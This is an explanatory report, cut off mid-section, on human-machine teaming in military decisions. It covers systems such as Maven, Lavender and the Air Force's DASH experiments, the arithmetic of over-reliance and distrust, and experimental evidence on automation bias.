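# Human-machine teaming in military decision-making: over-reliance, distrust, and the response of adversaries

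## How machine advice reaches a commander

In human-machine teaming for military decisions, software called a decision-support system analyses information and recommends something, such as a target, an assessment of the enemy or a plan, and a person decides whether to act on it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), a study of how officer cadets take advice from algorithms, defines such systems as ones whose suggestions a human expert can accept or reject. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks a target without a further human decision.

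Decision-support systems date from the 1970s. The early ones used decision trees that specialists wrote by hand (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026, *Stop Saying "AI"*), but developers now mostly train models on large amounts of data. An officer checking the output could in principle trace a hand-written rule from question to answer, which is not possible with a trained model.

Armed forces usually describe the arrangement as having a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve an action before it happens. The term doesn't specify what that person sees on the screen or how long they have to look at it, and most problems with machine advice start with those two conditions.

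### The systems in use

The best documented system is the US Maven Smart System, which puts sensor data and friendly positions on one map, highlights possible targets, and sends strike requests up the chain of command. It is built by the data company Palantir and grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps refined the system in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) studied through interviews and a visit.

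Use of Maven roughly doubled in 2026, from about 50,000 users in January to over 100,000 in September, according to James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Every US combatant command (the headquarters that run operations in a region or a function) had it by March (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*). The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). At the end of November, Adamowski (2026) reported in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* that Poland had signed a contract for it. That month, the Pentagon renamed the office in charge of Maven, formerly the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the "Super Intelligence Office", and said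 its mission had not changed (Military AI, 2026, *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'*).

Israel has used its two best-known systems, Lavender and Gospel, in Gaza. Lavender, according to Wood and colleagues, is essentially a database of individuals. It combines phone and messaging records, social-media connections and frequent changes of address into a risk score for each person, and flags the people with the highest scores for possible attack. Gospel evaluates buildings, bridges, tunnels and power installations, using drone footage, intercepted communications and surveillance data. Public knowledge of Lavender comes mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts. Israel has played down the technology, comparing it to a glorified Excel sheet, and maintains that a human operator must approve any lethal or destructive action.

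Ukraine's Delta system pools battlefield sensor data for soldiers to query and adds algorithmic recommendations. Kahn and colleagues group it with two other Ukrainian systems, GisArta and Kropyva.

Language models are the newest layer. In Maven, they answer questions in plain English, work through uploaded documents, and help analysts develop options. US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude this way in the 2026 war with Iran, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. After a dispute with Anthropic over limits on Claude's use, the Pentagon raised the number of AI vendors cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight in May. It also runs a general-purpose portal, where Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini in August, according to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. In June, the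 Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, announced Agent Network, a set of software agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn the findings into options for commanders "within seconds". The department says Agent Network does not itself select or strike targets. Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, noted continuing concerns about how to govern such agents.

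### From a sensor to an approved strike

Take a made-up case. A drone films a truck parked under trees, and the truck may be a missile launcher.

The film is one of many feeds. Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and on considerably more since, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The first step is data fusion, in which software lines up the feeds by place and time so that the truck on the video, a radio signal from the same grove and last week's satellite image are all attached to one point on the map. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, describes the result as an "object", a container for whatever the force knows about one person, place or thing.

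People used to join the data by hand, sometimes using printouts from terminals in different locations. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, estimated that 97 percent of the time went on gathering the data and 3 percent on analysing it. Fusion software therefore saves a great deal of time, but it also hides how the data were joined. Nobody checks the 
match when the software makes it, because nobody has seen the data yet. If the software attaches a radio signal to the wrong truck, the analyst sees a single object and may have no hint that the signal and the truck were detected separately.

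Next, a computer-vision model classifies what is in the imagery. Where it detects something resembling a launcher, it puts a yellow box on the user's screen. The volume of imagery makes a strong case for automating this step. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the firm's imagery. As a result, no person ever looks at most of the pictures.

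The model draws a box around a vehicle only if the vehicle's score passes a threshold that somebody has set. If 10 launchers are hidden among 10,000 vehicles, a model that flags 95 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else will box nine or ten launchers and about a hundred other vehicles. Fewer than one box in ten will contain a launcher, even though the error rates sound excellent. Raising the threshold removes some true boxes along with the false ones. An analyst can examine a false box, but nothing on the map marks a launcher that scored just below the threshold.

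Part of the argument over Lavender concerns this kind of setting. The press initially reported that operators approved strikes within seconds. Kahn and colleagues think that was probably incorrect, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, commanders made the consequential decision well before any particular name appeared on a screen.

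Next, the system may score the object and rank it in a list. The ranking doesn't show whether the first and second entries are nearly tied or far apart. A score of 0.9 can't be read as a 90 percent chance of being right unless someone has compared past scores with what was actually there. Analysts can rarely see which inputs raised the object's rank.

A person then reviews the model's detections. This is the best point in the chain to catch a mistake, because the evidence is still in a form that a human can judge. In Pfaff's example, if the model labels something a tank, an operator can check the sensor data to see whether it is one. Soldiers at Scarlet Dragon noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather shifted, and worked with the developers to improve it. Analysts have less time for each detection when more are waiting, and better detection makes the queue longer.

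If the analyst confirms the launcher, staff officers check its location, compare it with the commander's priorities and match it to a weapon. Maven also helps at this stage by ranking available aircraft or batteries by time to strike, distance and fuel. A legal adviser asks whether the truck is a lawful military target and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. The adviser works mostly from the file, so if its record of who lives beside the grove is a year old, sound legal reasoning can still lead to the wrong answer.

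At the end of this process, the commander sees a short prioritised list of targets and a proposed weapon. The discarded candidates and the doubts of earlier reviewers are usually lost unless somebody wrote them down. The same interface that shows the recommendation can transmit the order.

Probasco reports that Army leaders hoped units could make a thousand decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. If a cell of twenty people divided the work evenly and nobody checked anyone else's decisions, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

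Another weakness, which a list of steps tends to conceal, is that the approvals may not be independent. If an analyst, a staff officer, a lawyer and a commander all look at the same fused object, an error made in combining the feeds will get past all four unless someone goes back to the original feeds.

### From a commander's intent to a drafted plan

Advice about plans reaches a commander by another route. In the US Army's standard procedure, the staff receives and analyses a mission, then develops several candidate plans, called courses of action. It war-games each one against the enemy's likely responses and compares them. The commander picks one, and the staff writes the orders.

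Language models are used mainly at the stage where courses of action are developed. COA-GPT, an experimental Army system, roughly illustrates the process. According to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, its researchers found it a major difficulty to convey intent to the machine across a dispersed team, so they let leaders at several levels direct the planning agents by drawing on a shared map. The model drafts courses of action from the mission, the available forces and that intent. The staff edits and war-games them, then takes a recommendation to the commander.

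When a model gives planners three complete drafts, they don't see the options it never generated. They also have to look for the assumptions behind the drafts, for instance that a bridge will bear tanks or that the enemy will defend the town. A staff drafting by hand would run into such questions as it worked.

The tank test fails here because, as Pfaff observes, operators cannot know in advance whether a machine-written course of action will work, and can compare it only with their own experience. Even the outcome is weak evidence, since a plan that failed may have been the best available and one that succeeded may have rested on a spurious correlation. More data would not fully solve this problem. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) compare the enemy's next move to an opponent's next throw in rock, paper, scissors, where some of the uncertainty is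 irreducible. They also point out that few mathematical models of combat, other than those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated.

Numbers attached to a plan can make this worse, because a staff may mistake the plan's score for knowledge about the war. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) examines COA-GPT in light of the history of quantified planning. He recalls the body counts of the Vietnam War, which units inflated to please their superiors and from which Washington learned little about the enemy's determination. Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, favours tools like COA-GPT as an aid.

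Drafting plans has sped up more than checking them. A staff that receives ten drafts in the time it once took to write one can war-game a few properly, war-game all of them superficially, or have the machine do the war-gaming, in which case the same kind of model both writes and evaluates the plan. The model may also be new to its users. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires adoption of leading models within 30 days of release, which Kane and Chaudhry criticise as too little time to learn how each one fails.

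### The reported gains

Almost every account repeats the claim that the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of the US targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people, where the earlier cell had more than 2,000. Probasco reported this in 2024 about exercises, but the newsletter Tech Brew has since applied the same reduction, with an "apparently", to the war with Iran. Kahn and colleagues cite Probasco for a hundredfold cut in the *time* needed to target. The comparison between the two cells is of headcount, which also fell about a hundredfold, so the time claim deserves some caution.

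Other gains rest on the word of people close to the programmes:

| Reported gain | Who reported it |
|---|---|
| One system does work that took "eight or nine" | Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, quoted by CSIS |
| Computer vision speeds targeting tenfold, and language models add a further fivefold gain | An anonymous official of the US geospatial intelligence agency, in a book that CSIS cites |
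| About 100 targets a day from one Israeli system, against about 50 a year before | A former chief of staff of the Israeli military, cited by Tech Brew |

The clearest figure for planning comes from a vendor, Scale AI, whose sponsored page *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* advertises a 36 percent cut in planning time and points to work with the US Pacific and European commands. The direction of all these claims is believable, since software does take over hours of sorting and copying. But the figures measure volume, time and staff, not the share of recommendations that were right.

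### Four outcomes of advice

Once a recommendation reaches a person, it is either correct or wrong, and the person either follows it or rejects it. With the truck under the trees:

| | The person follows the advice | The person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is correct | The force strikes a real launcher | A real launcher drives away |
| The advice is wrong | The force strikes a farm truck | The analyst spots the hay bales and removes the box |

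Over-reliance, which psychologists call automation bias, means following machine advice further than its accuracy warrants, and it belongs in the lower left cell. Somebody who follows the system with the hay bales in plain view has over-relied on it, but being caught by a very accurate system's rare mistake is not necessarily over-reliance. Distrust, or algorithm aversion, belongs in the upper right cell. It means rejecting sound machine advice or preferring a human source that is no better.

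Researchers divide the mistakes of over-reliance into two kinds. An error of commission is acting on wrong machine advice, as in the strike on the farm truck. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no alert, as when the launcher scored just under the threshold and the operator took the empty patch of map to mean that nothing was there. Omissions fit the table less neatly, since there is no recommendation to accept or refuse. They are also harder to find afterwards, because there is no record of a bad recommendation.

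The aim is calibrated reliance, which means following advice when it is likely to be right and rejecting it when it is likely to be wrong. How often a person overrules the machine is a poor measure of this. If a machine makes 100 recommendations and 90 are correct, an officer who accepts them all makes 90 right decisions. One who rejects 20 at random will reject about 18 good ones and 2 bad ones, and so makes about 74 right decisions. A third officer, who rejects 8 of the 10 bad recommendations and 4 good ones, makes 94, so the officer who overruled the machine most often did worst. These totals also count a missed launcher and a bombed farm truck as equal mistakes, which no commander would, so the right amount of scepticism depends on how serious each error is as well as on how often the machine is right.

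## When a human and a machine together decide better than either alone

If a machine is right 90 times in 100 and the officer using it makes the right decision 94 times, the officer has improved on the machine. People in experiments usually fail to do this. For questions with two possible answers, such as whether a truck under the trees is a missile launcher, a short calculation shows what improving on the machine takes.

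### The arithmetic of following advice

Suppose an analyst forms an opinion before seeing the machine's. The analyst's own answer is right with probability h, and the machine's is right with probability m. Suppose too, for the moment, that their errors are independent, so that the machine does no worse on the cases the analyst gets wrong. Every case then falls into one of four groups:

- Both are right, with probability hm. The analyst has no reason to change anything, and the decision is right.
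- The analyst is right and the machine is wrong, with probability h(1 − m). The analyst switches to the wrong advice at rate b, so a share 1 − b of these decisions are right.
- The analyst is wrong and the machine is right, with probability (1 − h)m. The analyst refuses the right advice at rate v, so a share 1 − v of these decisions are right.
- Both are wrong. With only two answers available they have made the same mistake, and the decision is wrong.

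Adding up the right decisions gives:

Team accuracy = hm + h(1 − m)(1 − b) + (1 − h)m(1 − v)

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula to study medical and other civilian decisions. The rate b measures over-reliance and v measures distrust. Both cover only the cases where analyst and machine disagree, because advice that matches a person's own opinion gives them nothing to choose between. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance in the same way. To measure its own b and v, a headquarters would have to record its analysts' judgments before showing them the recommendation, in addition to logging recommendations and final decisions.

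Suppose an analyst working alone is right 70 percent of the time. When a trusting crew disagrees with the machine, it switches to wrong advice nine times in ten (b = 0.9) and refuses right advice one time in ten (v = 0.1). A sceptical crew switches to wrong advice only one time in ten (b = 0.1) but refuses right advice nearly half the time (v = 0.45).

| Accuracy of | With a machine that is right 90% of the time | With a machine that is right 60% of the time |
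|---|---|---|
| The analyst alone | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| The machine alone | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| The trusting crew | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| The sceptical crew | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| A crew that always knows which of the two to believe | 0.97 | 0.88 |

The trusting crew follows 90 percent of the advice it disagrees with, whether that advice is right or wrong. Its accuracy is therefore a weighted average of the machine's accuracy (90 percent) and the analyst's (10 percent), so it falls between the two. A crew that can't tell good advice from bad cannot be more accurate than the better of its two members, however much or little it trusts the machine.

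The sceptical crew can to some degree tell right advice from wrong, which is enough to beat both the machine and the unaided analyst when the crew has the poorer machine, but not when it has the better one. In 1,000 decisions with the better machine, the crew avoids 63 of the machine's 100 errors but loses about 120 of its right answers. To beat this machine, the crew would have to reject wrong advice at almost four times the rate at which it rejects right advice, and it manages only twice the rate.

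Trust is the better of these two habits when the machine is right more than about 84 percent of the time, and scepticism is better below that. This threshold applies to the machine's accuracy in the case at hand, which an average can hide. A classifier that is right 95 percent of the time on six clear days and 60 percent on one foggy day averages 90 percent over the week. A trusting crew would do worse on the foggy day than it would with the machine off. An enemy may also lower the machine's accuracy on purpose.

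### Shared errors, unequal costs and lack of time

It is a strong assumption that the human and the machine make mistakes independently. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026), which proposes pairing people with different models for different cases, treats independence as most plausible on easy cases, where human mistakes are rare and more or less random. The assumption fails when something in the case, such as an artefact in an image, misleads both. The same problem arises when a military analyst looks only at a badly fused object.

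Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, give the chance that both are wrong when their errors have a correlation ρ. In the notation used here:

Probability that both are wrong = (1 − h)(1 − m) + ρ√[h(1 − h)m(1 − m)]

At ρ = 0 the errors are independent and the second term disappears. In the earlier example, the analyst's accuracy is 0.7 and the machine's is 0.9, so the machine makes 100 errors in 1,000 decisions. If the errors are independent, the analyst alone would have answered 70 of those 100 cases correctly. With a correlation of 0.3, the number drops to 29. The accuracy of the crew that always knows which of the two to believe falls from 97 to 93 percent, and that of the sceptical crew falls from 84 to 82 percent. The trusting crew stays at 88 percent because it doesn't distinguish good advice from bad.

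Guo and colleagues also derive a correlation threshold above which no method of weighing the two answers by confidence can beat the better member. Their predictions closely matched the results from 4,000 pairings of people and image-recognition models. The simple form of the threshold holds only when both members do little better than a coin flip, so it gives no usable number for an accurate targeting system. The result also doesn't cover discussion that produces an answer neither member had at the start, which is closer to what a staff does with a language model.

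*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) tested current models on real forecasting questions and found that they mostly lacked the pattern of errors that would let a person and a model improve on each other. Prompts meant to make the model err on different questions from the human had little effect. A more accurate model may therefore be no better as a partner if its remaining errors fall on cases that people also get wrong.

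The formula also counts every mistake as equally bad. Two crews might each make 120 errors in 1,000 decisions, one by missing 100 launchers and striking 20 farm trucks, the other by missing 20 launchers and striking 100 farm trucks. Both score 0.88. If a commander regards a wrongful strike as five times as bad as a missed launcher, the second crew has done 2.6 times as much damage by that measure. The same commander should order a strike only when the chance that the truck is a launcher exceeds five in six. A crew following that rule should accept the machine's recommendation to strike much less readily than its recommendation to hold fire, so a single b and a single v no longer describe good practice.

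The analyst needs time to form an opinion. Suppose the sceptical crew, working with the 60 percent machine, can examine only a fifth of the recommendations and accepts the others unread. Its accuracy falls from 0.77 to 0.63, below what the analyst would achieve with no machine. The crew would have to examine nearly three-fifths to match the unaided analyst. With the 90 percent machine, accepting everything unread does not lower accuracy on average, so a crew could do it for a long time without seeing any harm.

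The formula fits plans less well than targets because a commander can accept part of a plan. In an experiment on treating sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, participants chose a combination of fluids and blood-pressure drugs from a grid, with or without AI advice. According to *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), participants who received poor advice could preserve the quality of their decisions by choosing a treatment one step away from the recommended one. A count of accepted and refused advice would not show this adjustment. A staff officer makes the same kind of choice by keeping the machine's route but changing the start time.

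### What experiments have found

The best-known measurement comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations scored 0.64 standard deviations above people alone, but 0.23 below whichever of the two was better alone (both measured as Hedges' g).

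The average hides a split. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination trailed it by 0.54. Two tasks from one of the pooled studies illustrate this, since the design and the AI's accuracy were the same in both:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
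| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging advice about it. Another reason is arithmetic. If human and AI errors were independent, participants could beat their own unaided score on the birds by accepting right advice 1.6 times as often as wrong advice. To beat the AI on the reviews, participants had to reject wrong advice 2.2 times as often as right advice. The reviews therefore required them to tell right advice from wrong more reliably, although they barely did better than guessing at the task itself.

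Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a follow-up in *AutoAnalysis* that covered only generative AI and shared almost no studies with the first analysis. AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. Only 171 comparisons also included AI working alone, and in those the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35. The margins of error for the old and new shortfalls overlap, so the gap may not have grown, but there is no sign that newer AI has closed it.

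Neither analysis is about soldiers, and the newer one pools gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality. It also includes only peer-reviewed work, so its models are older than those now in use. The two baselines are still relevant to different military questions. If law or policy requires a person to approve a strike, the team should be compared with a person working without a machine, and on that measure the machine usually helps. The team's shortfall against its better member matters for the claim that human approval makes the outcome more accurate. When the machine is the better of the two, human approval often makes the outcome less accurate, so approval has to be justified by responsibility, law or the chance that the machine is in unfamiliar conditions.

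Both the data and the theory suggest dividing the task between the person and the AI. In the 2026 analysis, combinations that did this performed better than those in which both answered the same question. This is a correlation across studies, and the analysis calls for controlled experiments to test it. In a headquarters, dividing the task would mean having a machine measure distances and fuel while an officer judges what the enemy is doing, rather than having the machine produce a complete answer for the officer to approve.

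Some of the pessimism may come from how researchers run these studies. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten included feedback to participants on whether their answers were right. Without feedback, the human and AI together tended to do worse than the better of the two alone (−0.17). With it, they tended to do better (+0.12), though neither figure differed clearly from zero. When the AI also explained its answers, the gap was wider (−0.31 without feedback and +0.30 with it), but the second figure comes from only 24 comparisons. None of the studies varied the feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could be responsible. Such feedback is hard to get in war, where an analyst may not learn whether an assessment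 was right until days later, if ever.

Another approach, which *Beyond AI advice* calls a hybrid confirmation tree, has a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides without AI advice. Berger and colleagues simulated this procedure using more than 41,000 human judgments from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection. The AI was right 77 percent of the time. The procedure was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. People who received advice had mostly stuck to their first answer, which protected them from wrong advice but also meant they rejected much of the right advice.

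With the numbers used earlier, and a second analyst as good as the first, this procedure would score 0.87 with the better machine and 0.74 with the poorer one. It is never the best option in the example, but it avoids the trusting crew's drop to 0.61. It requires a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset. It is also vulnerable to errors that people and the AI share. The second person sided with the AI in 71 percent of disputes when the AI was right, but overruled it in only 47 percent when it was wrong, which suggests that many of the AI's errors fell on cases that people also found hard.

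### The Air Force's planning experiments

The closest military test is a US Air Force series called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). At each two-week event in Las Vegas, companies and a team of military programmers write software for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons in a fight. The battle managers try the software in simulated combat. Most of the official figures come from articles by Henley, an Air Force public affairs writer.

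In DASH 1, in April 2025, US and Canadian battle managers judged which actions, from attack to rescue, were possible, permissible and desirable in response to something they had detected. They worked through one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. With the software, the team's average decision time fell by a factor of seven, and the software generated three times as many valid solutions, according to *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025). The software's error rate was "on par with human error". Because the battle managers always used the software second, some of the gain in speed may reflect practice.

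Later that year, DASH 2 tested software for choosing the best available weapon for a given target. Henley reported in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and offered 30 times as many options as human-only teams. It was again as accurate as people. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to over 90 percent.

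Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Anyone reviewing all of one tool's solutions in that hour would have had about 0.6 seconds for each. People don't need to read all of the roughly 300 solutions to each problem, but if they read only some, the ones they see depend on the software's ranking. If 70 percent of a tool's 6,000 solutions were valid, 1,800 would be wrong.

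Errors in AI-written plans may be hard to spot. Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme behind DASH, said staff wrote three plans in about 16 minutes while the AI tools wrote ten in roughly eight seconds, but not all ten were workable. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the mistakes were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. To catch a mistake like that, a reviewer needs to know about sensors and have time to check the plan carefully.

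At DASH 3, in September 2025, US, Canadian and British operators and software from seven teams produced full courses of action for problems such as long-range strikes, electronic warfare and moving aircraft to new bases. Henley (2026) reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people took about 19 minutes and that 48 percent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The machines took less than a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans were valid.

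This comparison is between the best of several tools and typical human participants, who worked under difficult conditions. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, explained the caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave operators stressful problems outside their normal training, with an hour to solve them and about 20 pages of background to read. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The data were unclassified substitutes for real data, and the company behind the 97 percent figure had cleaned and reformatted all of them beforehand. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that writing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. However, the tools were prototypes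 from a two-week event in 2025, and newer models may do better.

The official account does not report what share of the plans people produced with the software were valid, the figure most needed for a study of teaming. One lieutenant called some of the machine's outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. The team may have done better than the tool alone if people improved those outputs. But if people replaced a fifth of the best tool's plans with their own, without being able to tell which were bad, the share of valid plans would have dropped from 97 percent to about 87 percent.

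In May 2026 the Air Force chained the three functions together, using a different company's software for each. An Air Force captain said the team could now do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one used to take (Henley, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). The article gives no error rate. Errors can accumulate in such a chain. If each of three tools is independently right 90 percent of the time and nobody corrects errors between them, all three will be right in only 73 percent of cases. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that analysis was still under way and that early trends showed much faster decisions (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

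Ohlund has also described a shift from a human in the loop to a human "on the loop". In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, he said the computer would make, prioritise and sequence all the recommendations, and the person would "just make some final decisions". Someone in that role may never form the separate opinion needed to counter the machine's errors.

The latest DASH, which the Air Force described in September 2026, put a Space Force officer in charge of a mixed crew. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley quotes the lead scientist saying a well-designed team can free an operator's mental resources, but gives no figures for speed or validity. The Air Force's research laboratory did record process measurements for runs with and without the companies' software.

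## Why people follow wrong machine advice

Checking a machine's advice takes effort, and people check less carefully when the advice is usually good. Psychologists first studied this in cockpits and industrial control rooms, and later in hospitals. They have run few experiments with soldiers, so most of the evidence on how over-reliance arises comes from civilians doing jobs such as prescribing drugs or reading tissue slides.

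### Attention moves to other work

Suppose a watch officer has to follow a radio net, a chat window and a map on which software is marking vehicles. The officer will tend to focus on the radio and the chat, because nothing else is handling them. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, Parasuraman and Manzey call this complacency and report that it occurs when manual tasks compete with an automated one for the operator's attention. Without ever having to decide to trust the software, the officer looks at the map less often, perhaps without noticing.

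Looking less often can also be sensible. Many models of monitoring assume that people look at information according to how useful they expect it to be and how much it costs to get, as *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* explains. In its simplest form, a check is worth making when:

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the advice is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal the error, L is the harm from acting on it, and c is the time and effort the check takes. If the machine is wrong one time in ten and a check reveals half of its errors, an analyst finds one error in every 20 checks on average, which takes an hour at three minutes a check. If the machine is wrong one time in a thousand, finding one error takes 100 hours, and few people would keep checking for that long.

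In a targeting cell, checking the machine's advice immediately delays the analyst and lengthens the queue, while the harm of a wrong strike falls mostly on somebody else. The analyst also has to guess how likely the machine is to be wrong, and people guess badly when failures are very rare. Operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the possibility of an error, according to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*.

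### How a consistently accurate machine can let more errors through

*Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed 40 studies, selected from 890 papers, in which people made errors while using automation. The review found that people made significantly more errors of over-reliance when the automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied (quoted in Kahn and colleagues).

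A likely reason is that someone who has seen the machine fail knows that it can and has some idea of what a failure looks like, while someone who has only watched it succeed for a month does not. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people detected more of a system's failures when it was less reliable, though still fewer than people doing the task by hand.

Whether the total number of uncaught errors rises depends on how quickly checking falls away. The catch rates in this table are invented:

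| Machine is right | Its errors in 1,000 cases | Share the crew catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 100 | 60% | 40 |
| 95% of the time | 50 | 10% | 45 |
| 99% of the time | 10 | 0% | 10 |

Halving the machine's errors increases the number that go uncaught only if the share the crew misses more than doubles. Between the first and second rows, that share rises from 40 to 90 percent, so slightly more errors go uncaught with the better machine. In the third row, nobody checks the machine, but fewer errors go uncaught than in either of the other rows.

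The danger is greater when conditions change. Suppose fog cuts the accuracy of the first two machines to 60 percent, and both crews keep their old habits for a while. In 1,000 cases, the crew accustomed to the 90 percent machine lets 160 errors through, while the crew accustomed to the 95 percent machine lets through 360.

Heavy reliance on a machine is not wrong in itself. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of US Navy F/A-18 pilots, who are instructed in their manual to stay off the controls during a catapult launch because the flight computer handles it better. The flight computer does one narrow job under conditions the Navy knows well, whereas a classifier looking for hidden launchers works under conditions that an enemy is trying to change.

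### Advice takes the place of a search

The psychologists Mosier and Skitka, who introduced the idea of automation bias, described it as using a machine's output in place of a careful search for information. The user has the time and evidence to check the advice, but treats it as though it were already the result of such a search.

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested how wrong computer alerts affect prescribing by 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each student prescribed drugs for nine invented patients on a simulated hospital system. Every patient's list included one drug that was clearly unsafe for that patient. The system gave no alerts for three patients, correctly flagged the unsafe drug for another three, and missed the unsafe drug but flagged a safe one for the remaining three. The students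 could open a standard drug reference from the same screen. The instructions warned them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and told them to always double-check.

| Share of cases in which students | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the unsafe drug (omission) | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Withheld a safe drug (commission) | 7% | 5% | 64% |

Students missed the unsafe drug far more often when a working alert system failed to flag it than when they had no alert system. They seem to have taken the lack of an alert as evidence that the drug was safe. An analyst makes the same mistake by assuming that an area has no launchers because none are marked on the map.

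The aid could still be worth having, because it would reduce the number of missed drugs overall if it failed in fewer than about 59 percent of cases and the students' habits stayed the same. But even a small share of false alerts would leave patients worse off, because students rarely withheld a safe drug when working alone, so correct alerts had little to improve. Targeting has a similar asymmetry if a crew working by hand misses many launchers but seldom mistakes a farm truck for one.

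Failing to open the reference only partly explains why people follow wrong advice. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which some people looked at all the information they needed to reject the advice but still followed it, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". A log entry that an analyst opened the drone footage is therefore not proof that the analyst weighed it.

It is less clear how much the difficulty of checking advice matters. Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in people doing a single task, typically a diagnosis in which the advice was hard to verify, although specialists had generally believed that it occurs only when people do several tasks at once. But they called the literature fragmented, and few of the studies tested whether the bias was statistically significant against a control. In the prescribing experiment, neither interruptions nor raising the number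 of facts in a case from six to 17 made a difference to the bias. The easy cases may already have been hard enough to cause it, since students working alone missed the unsafe drug in 46 percent of them.

Language models add another difficulty because they give reasons with their answers. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that when a recommendation is fluent and coherent, doctors put less effort into thinking of alternatives. There is some evidence that people judge such reasons by the wrong features. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of quiz teams working with AI, explanations for correct answers tended to show a grasp of the question and coherent reasoning, but the players relied more on surface features such as quotations.

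### The first answer becomes the starting point

People who do think about a problem may begin from the machine's answer and not move far enough away from it. Psychologists call this anchoring, and for numerical estimates they measure it with the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

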